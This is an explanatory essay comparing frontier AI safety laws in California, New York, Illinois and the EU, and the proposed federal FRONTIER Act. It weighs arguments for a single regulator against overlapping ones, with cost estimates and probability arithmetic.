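# One regulator or several for frontier AI, and what a firm owes when their rules conflict

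## Who regulates frontier AI today, and what "one" or "several" regulators means

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three American state statutes define these companies, called frontier developers, as those that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. California's statute took effect in January 2026, the European Union began to enforce its own rules in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois statutes take effect on 1 January 2027. People disagree over who should write such rules. Some favour one authority, some several governments at once, some legal systems that compete to attract those they govern, and some private bodies licensed by government. A further question is what a company owes when two authorities' rules conflict.

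### One model, four jurisdictions

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue trains one model using 3 × 10^26 operations and offers it to customers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

*California SB 53*, an act of the California Legislature (2025), requires the developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer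 or user. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that would signal such a risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts).

Under SB 53, the developer chooses and writes down its own safety thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them. The law itself sets no safety threshold, so the firm writes much of what people call "California's rules".

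At or before release, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the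 penalty clause does not cover it.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of this almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten subjects and the revenue threshold. But it gives developers much less time to report an incident. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

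New York also adds an administrator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which sits inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT naming its major owners and paid its share of the cost of oversight. DIGIT can write further rules, including extra reporting duties, and can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. The Attorney General must sue to impose the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state has opened its registration portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies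 submit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same scale of penalties, a similar registration system and the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which a developer must hire starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor has access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

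The auditor checks only whether the developer complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely and has a stronger enforcer. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the provider is located. Its thresholds are lower than the American ones. Under the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, although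 the Commission, the Union's executive, is reviewing that figure. Article 52 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition for systemic risk or the provider knows that it will.

A provider of such a model must assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds providers whether or not they sign. Signatories must send a report on the model's characteristics, risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, before placing the model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) counts this among the code's most notable commitments. Signatories must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. They have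 five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risk, fine the provider, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence that starts with documents, because the office cannot judge compliance without reliable information. In practice, the office first tries what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues and uses its formal powers only if those fail.

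Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is $300 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove 300 violations to reach the same sum. None of the three state acts includes a power to pull a model from the market because it is dangerous.

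| | California Legislature, SB 53 | New York State Senate, RAISE Act | Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | European Commission, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Over 10^23 operations and able to generate language; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 |
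| Framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same as California | Same as California, from 2028 | Under the code, a safety framework, plus a model report to the AI Office before release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, with separate deadlines for other serious harm |
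| Audits | None required | None required | Yearly, by an independent third party, from 2028 | No yearly audit; the code provides for outside evaluation, and the AI Office can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
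| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General; emergency management agency for registration | AI Office |

The deadlines are the most visible difference in the table, but I think the definitions behind them are more important.

If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would owe no report on that ground under the three state acts, which treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the European code, the developer would have five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. The rules also differ in which models they cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three state acts, but European law presumes that it poses systemic risk.

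### Who enforces what inside the European Union

The European Union splits AI supervision between central and national bodies. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems within their borders, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the Union's own institutions (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

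The act distinguishes a model from the systems built on it, and in July 2026 the European Union amended it to change who supervises those systems. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the underlying model, and over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises a developer that builds a chatbot on its own model, while a national authority supervises an unrelated company that builds a recruitment tool on the same model.

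National authorities still supervise some of the developer's own systems, namely those related to products already under EU safety legislation and those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. If a national authority suspects an infringement involving a system the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to assess it, and the office has four months to state whether it will act.

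### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, report a safety incident or submit a model for testing before release. The federal government invites developers to submit models for voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Department of Commerce.

### Single, overlapping and competing regulators

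A single regulator is one authority whose safety rules on a given matter exclude all others. The AI Office comes close to this for general-purpose models under the AI Act. Regulators overlap when two or more public authorities each bind the same firm on the same matter. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will overlap because a developer will have to report the same grave incident with a model to all three.

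Regulators compete when a firm or a person can choose whose rules to follow, so that one regulator can lose its subjects to another. Such a system is usually called a polycentric legal order, in which several rule-makers operate side by side and none has final authority over the rest.

None of the four jurisdictions competes in that way. Each is a territorial monopoly, a rule-maker whose rules bind everyone in its territory whether or not they chose it. A developer gains little by moving its head office, because the RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. To escape New York's rules, the developer would have to keep its model out of New York, because it cannot choose to follow California's rules there instead.

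Preemption means that federal law displaces state or local law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. If Congress set a national deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, Illinois could shorten its own to 24 hours only if the federal deadline were a floor. Some proposals would have Congress set a floor and leave states free to go further. The FRONTIER Act is part of the same dispute over how much authority states should keep.

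President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order does not itself preempt or repeal those laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

California and Illinois have each chosen to have one rule-writer for frontier AI within the state, limiting their cities' powers much as they may fear Washington will limit theirs. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk adopted since the start of 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 makes the regulation of frontier models an exclusive power of the state.

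### Rule-writers, enforcers and rulebooks

People debating "one regulator or several" often confuse three numbers: how many bodies write rules, how many enforce them, and how many distinct sets of requirements a firm has to meet. A reform can change one of these numbers without changing the others.

The three American states have separate legislatures and attorneys general but nearly the same rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that California and New York mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports. This is nearly right, but New York requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks and that a strict enforcer might rely on. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard,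 since developers will offer their models in all of them. That holds for the frameworks but less well for incident deadlines, registration and audits, where a developer has to meet the strictest state's rule on each point and file separately with all three. The rules may also diverge, since DIGIT can add reporting duties that neither of the other states has.

The statutes also provide a way for a developer to follow a single set of rules that several governments could enforce. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as compliant with the state's reporting section. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it violates the California act,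 and the state's Attorney General can sue. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois lets federal rules substitute for its whole act, but only if they also require independent audits.

For most AI systems, the European Union has one act passed by one legislature, rather than similar acts passed by three. Authorities in 27 member states apply that act, and they can read the same article differently, so its application may vary between countries.

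One regulator can also enforce several laws. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security reports that the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The Commission now enforces both laws against AI built into the largest platforms. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, authorities are therefore to take account of fines already imposed on a provider for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate.

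## The case for one authority

Supporters of a single regulator base their argument on the fact that a frontier developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House told Congress that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

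*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the economic reasoning. One line of economic theory holds that each matter should be regulated by the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policies. A state that regulates training meets neither condition well. It has few specialists, and people in the other 49 states bear much of the cost of its rules without having voted for the legislators who wrote them. Local rules are useful where markets differ from place to place, as in housing or insurance, but customers in Ohio and Oregon get the same frontier model, and a developer could hardly train a separate one for each state.

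Supporters also point to resources that only a national government has. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, lists classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and specialists in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defence. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator needs to know which steps weapon-builders find hard, and governments keep much of that secret, so a state emergency office cannot look it up. Fu and Phillips-Robins also compare AI with older technologies. Thousands of scientists work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. Few states could match either agency's staffing.

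This is a good reason to have a federal evaluator but a weaker one for barring states from acting, because a federal laboratory could share its findings with states, which could then enforce their own laws.

The clearest example behind the complaint about duplicate rules is the incident reports that a developer will owe to three states at once. The second and third reports take up staff time during an emergency and add little to what the first official already knows. The complaint is weaker where the rules differ. California has no equivalent of Illinois's yearly audit, so a law that eliminated the audit as duplication would remove a check that nobody else performs.

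The three state acts do not provide for stopping a dangerous model, and supporters of a single authority think that somebody must be able to do so within days, for the whole country. That is hard to dispute, but it does not follow that only one authority should have that power. Ten regulators with the power would stop a dangerous model sooner than one would, but they would also stop more safe ones. Exclusive authority adds finality for the developer, who can carry on once the one regulator is satisfied. Anyone who wants exclusivity on this ground therefore has to show that mistaken stops would be common or damaging.

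### What duplicate rules cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Its paper, *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), attributes $39 billion of this to cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion to extra tax receipts. The trade group lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

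The contract figure starts from the $1.3 trillion that the federal government would spend on professional services over ten years. CCIA multiplies its own finding that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive by an assumed 20 percent rise in adoption under uniform rules. This gives a 3 percent saving, which CCIA assumes contractors would pass on in full through lower prices. It offers no evidence for the 20 percent. The multiplication is also correct only if the share of these workers who use AI rises by 20 percentage points. If 40 percent use it today, a 20 percent increase brings the share to 48 percent. Those eight extra points would save 1.2 percent, or about $16 billion.

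A much larger problem is with the tax figure, which credits federal preemption with all the growth forecast from AI. CCIA borrows a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035. On a projected economy of $44 trillion, that is about $659 billion in the final year, of which the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent, or $114 billion. The revenue over ten years adds up to $561 billion. But CCIA's table compares output "with federal preemption" to the official baseline, which in effect assumes that none of the 1.5 percent would arrive if state laws stayed in force. In its text, CCIA makes a far milder claim, that adoption "would likely slow significantly". If state laws reduced the gain by a tenth, the lost revenue would be $56 billion by the same arithmetic, and the analysis gives no basis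 for judging whether a tenth is too high or too low.

CCIA's chief economist, Wagener, has published another estimate for the same policy, of up to $269 billion. Congress can learn little from a method that can produce either figure.

The estimate also covers many laws that have almost nothing to do with training frontier models. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on every subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that most of the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024 were narrow. For example, 22 states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual imagery made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a survey in which 65 percent of small businesses worried about the cost of conflicting state and local AI rules. That survey also has almost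 no bearing on training frontier models, because no small business trains models with 10^26 operations.

A modest version of the cost argument still holds. A single filing would avoid the waste of filing the same document three times. But the published figures do not measure that waste, and it is probably small for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

### Light rules or close supervision

People who want one authority disagree about what it should do. Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rests on the belief that American companies are racing foreign adversaries and will lose if regulation slows them. On this view, the patchwork of state laws itself endangers national security. The order also objects that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination may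 force models to give false answers.

The order's measures target the states. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order sets no rules for developers, but it instructs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

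The March 2026 framework followed from this order. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", but to let states keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning powers and control over their own AI purchases. It also asked Congress to rely on existing sector regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body. No existing sector regulator oversees the training of general-purpose models. On frontier risk, the White House recommended only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and make plans for potential concerns.

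Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology infers in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that the administration would like Congress to bar states from regulating development and then decline to regulate it federally. That reading seems right. There is also a legal difficulty because, as Just Security points out, "undue burden" comes from constitutional doctrine on interstate commerce and has no established meaning in preemption law. Courts would have to decide case by case which state laws survive, and companies would wait years for the uniformity they were promised.

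Some White House allies ask for less. Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) calls for a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress develops a lasting national framework. The override would give developers immediate relief but reduce the pressure on Congress to finish the framework.

By contrast, Peter Wills wants AI companies to face something like bank supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), he describes two powers that let bank supervisors do more than check compliance with fixed rules. They can routinely obtain non-public information by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They also have discretion over how to respond to what they learn, from giving quiet advice to delaying a product launch.

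Wills proposes that the legislature forbid companies from training AI models above a computing threshold unless they submit to supervision. Officials would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could require changes to a system, delay its release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also see unannounced models that companies use internally. Wills prefers this to detailed rules because many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so a government should build up knowledge first and restrict later if necessary.

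Wills acknowledges that discretion invites arbitrary decisions and leaves companies unsure how to comply. Supervisors may also defer too much to firms that could hire them at twice the salary, and the secrets they hold make them a target for hackers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a later LessWrong post that builds on Wills's work, singles out regulatory capture as a problem this model is prone to.

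In the spring of 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets, although supervisors had access to all three banks' books. Tarullo (2026) uses those failures in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* to ask whether supervision works. American bank supervision is also not an example of a single authority, since state-chartered banks answer to both state and federal supervisors. Wills's argument favours some concentration, because officials learn most when they can compare every leading developer's practices, but two supervisors who shared their files could make the same comparison.

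OpenAI's blueprint falls between these positions. The company calls its plan "reverse federalism." It argues that states tried out frontier safety laws, that a consensus formed around SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and that Congress should now enact that consensus and preempt state laws on the same risks. The plan would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now tests models only with developers' agreement, permanent legal status, funding and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had the capacity, it would evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers could not opt out.

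Although the blueprint emphasizes federal expertise, it gives neither CAISI nor anyone else the power to block the release of a dangerous model. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that arrangement.

The White House and OpenAI would both take frontier safety regulation away from the states, and Wills would give a government agency some control over training. But the White House would use national authority to keep rules few, while Wills would use it to put officials inside the companies. The argument that training is a national activity doesn't favor either approach. The arguments about scarce expertise and emergency stops count against the March framework, which provides for no new regulator and no stop order.

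### When Congress has displaced state law

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has overridden state law on earlier technologies, it has usually done so for one of three reasons.

Congress has often wanted uniform rules for a national industry. After fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, it created a federal aviation agency in 1958 with exclusive control of the airspace. Car makers resisted California's first limits on exhaust emissions in the early 1960s, and asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began drafting their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek a waiver, since the industry had found it could accept two standards but not many.

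Congress has also acted to restrain a single outlier state. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Vermont's isolation alone would not have been enough to make Congress act. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending.

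The remaining reason is expertise, as with drugs and nuclear power.

The conditions under which Congress acted matter more for frontier AI than its reasons. Congress has typically replaced the state laws it removed with a federal rule, and the Supreme Court has held that it may not bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct there. The major laws were usually bipartisan. They passed when industry feared a growing number of state rules more than any one federal rule, and before the state rules had become entrenched. Congress seldom took over a whole field. When it standardised nutrition labels, for instance, it wrote strict rules and let states enforce them but not change them.

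The March framework looks weak by these standards because it would remove state rules on training without replacing them. In September 2025, before any of the three state frontier statutes had become law, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, but that the feared chaos had not arrived. The three statutes have since created a patchwork of state rules, though so far their requirements are nearly the same.

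Fu and Phillips-Robins also caution that a single regulator does not necessarily mean less regulation. Critics accuse both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation well beyond what safety justifies. If one body controls the only route to market, its delays hold up every firm.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925, comes closer to the historical pattern. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

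| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at or before release; incident report within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
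| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

The spending test covers companies that the state laws treat lightly. A laboratory that has raised and spent billions but sold little would be "large" under the bill, even though its revenue would be far below California's $500 million threshold. Unlike the state acts, the bill would make the theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. Penalties run to $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a 300-day violation could cost $300 million.

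A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. Within 180 days, this official would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a choice that SB 53 largely leaves to developers.

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework, much as in Illinois. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The IVO must report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary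 of Commerce.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. For example, the Secretary might serve a provisional order on 1 March, on a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. The developer would have until 11 March to request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. If the developer asked on the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, on 15 April, unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order containing a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order made that day would run for 90 days, to 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

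No court could review the provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional claims. This would let the government act quickly, but a developer might lose up to 45 days of business, the limit on a provisional order, without a judge examining it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill also makes this procedure the only way any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

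Under Section 9, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that states create after the bill passes, which would spare SB 53, or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, shows that the sponsors meant the second, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. As introduced, the bill sets a federal ceiling, although Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan released the outline of a revision that would turn it into a floor.

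States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses that deploy or use AI, their protections for minors and their control over government purchases. They might also keep more than the sponsors intended, including the power to forbid a model's release even after losing their reporting laws. An earlier version of New York's bill would have barred the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of grave harm. Section 9 does not obviously cover such a ban, because the ban is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or incident reporting.

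Federal and state authorities would also continue to share enforcement. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue for the federal penalties or for an injunction. The state would have to notify the US Attorney General, who could intervene, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's on hold. There would be one set of rules and potentially more than fifty enforcers, the same division Congress chose for nutrition labels. If a federal administration lost interest in enforcing the law, California could still enforce it, but could not go beyond the federal rules.

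The case for one authority depends on expertise, which the bill does less to supply. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the Under Secretary's position is created by a single line in the definitions, although most of the system depends on it. The bill's fees cover only the cost of registration. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress fund CAISI and let it recruit quickly at competitive pay before giving it new duties. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to write the main rules, with whatever staff the Department of Commerce could find.

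### One authority for the world

If training is too large an activity for California to govern, it may be too large for the United States. Models cross national borders as easily as state ones, and so would a pathogen that a model helped someone make. The White House applies the argument only within the United States because it regards other countries as rivals in a race. People who see the technology itself as the main danger have less reason to limit the argument to one country.

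Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examined the history of trade, environmental and other treaties to see what a central body for AI would gain and lose. One gain is coherence. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No authority oversaw both the ozone and climate treaties, and the conflict between them lasted for decades. The World Trade Organization shows the influence a central body can have, since negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. A single forum is also cheaper to attend, which matters most to poor countries, and it would not have to compete with a dozen others for the same few machine-learning experts.

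The objections to a single authority are that it would be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Agreement tends to be hardest to reach when a few states hold most of the stakes in a technology and private firms know more about it than governments do, and both are true of AI. Once a central body exists, lobbyists need to influence only that body, and if it fails it may discredit better proposals. But a fragmented system can also favor powerful states and firms, because they can afford to send people to every forum and small ones cannot.

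A global authority would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. The choice is especially difficult for frontier AI because a strict body would govern very little without the countries that host the leading developers, and those countries have the most to lose from joining.

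Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They advised watching whether the scattered institutions organised themselves. Newer writing has mostly moved away from the idea of a single body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when people in the debate gave up on transnational coherence, and warns that those still waiting for global governance may wait a long time. This political forecast leaves open whether a global authority would be worth having if governments could agree on one. OpenAI wants a single framework inside the United States but asks for much less abroad: compatible national rules, trusted channels for sharing information and a network of safety institutes that could develop common tests.

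## The case for overlapping governments

An authority with exclusive power over frontier AI may fail because its legislature is deadlocked, its officials misjudge a risk, or the government of the day does not want to regulate. When several governments can regulate the same companies, one can act if another does not. This has already happened in the United States, where three states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not.

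Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, calls this the benefit of a federal system in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). The deadlock may well continue. At a 1 December debate, reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, was not confident that one would. If Congress barred the states from acting now and wrote its own rules later, no American government would regulate frontier safety in between.

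States can also repair a bad law without waiting for the rest of the country. Colorado passed an act against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Its attorney general, Weiser, wrote in a letter to Congress on a proposed AI moratorium that the law had "much room for improvement", though he opposed the moratorium. In May 2026 the governor signed a lighter replacement based on giving notice, and no other state had to change anything. But a state can weaken its law just as easily. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC complained that the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original act, so Colorado may have been responding to the lawsuits as much as to the law's faults.

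Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, uses the history of electricity regulation to argue for keeping several governments involved (*AI Federalism*, 2025). In the 1880s a power station had to be within a few miles of its customers, and American cities did most of the regulation. States began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. Bullock points out that nobody could have worked out that division a few years after the technology was invented. A law that barred states from regulating electricity at the start would have left the federal government responsible for licensing electricians.

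Bullock nonetheless concedes that frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government would ideally regulate. The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the governors would leave national and international risks to the federal government and let states govern how AI is used in fields they already oversee. Fiefia also assigns catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, yet he plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. His two positions are consistent if Utah is acting in place of a federal regulator that does not exist yet. But they don't justify states keeping the power once a competent federal regulator exists, so supporters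 of overlap also need an argument about mistakes.

### What a second and third regulator add

Suppose a safeguard is needed, and each of three regulators has a 70 percent chance of requiring it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, so the chance that at least one requires it is 97.3 percent. One regulator's requirement is enough to get the safeguard adopted if the developer offers the same model everywhere and so has to satisfy the strictest regulator.

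The same arithmetic applies to bad rules. If each regulator has a 20 percent chance of imposing a needless restriction, the chance that all three refrain is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. The developer then faces a 48.8 percent chance of at least one needless restriction.

| Independent regulators | Chance that at least one requires a needed safeguard | Chance that at least one imposes a needless restriction |
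|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 91% | 36% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 48.8% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 89.3% |

The second regulator adds 21 percentage points of protection and 16 points of needless restriction. The third adds only 6.3 points of protection and 12.8 of needless restriction. If cases that need a safeguard are as common as cases that don't, a third regulator is worth having only when missing a needed safeguard does at least twice as much harm as imposing a needless restriction. This condition is easily met if the safeguard might prevent mass deaths and the restriction is an unnecessary report, but much harder to meet if the restriction keeps a useful medical model off the market for a year. A tenth regulator would add almost no protection, so the argument favours a few regulators and gives little support to fifty.

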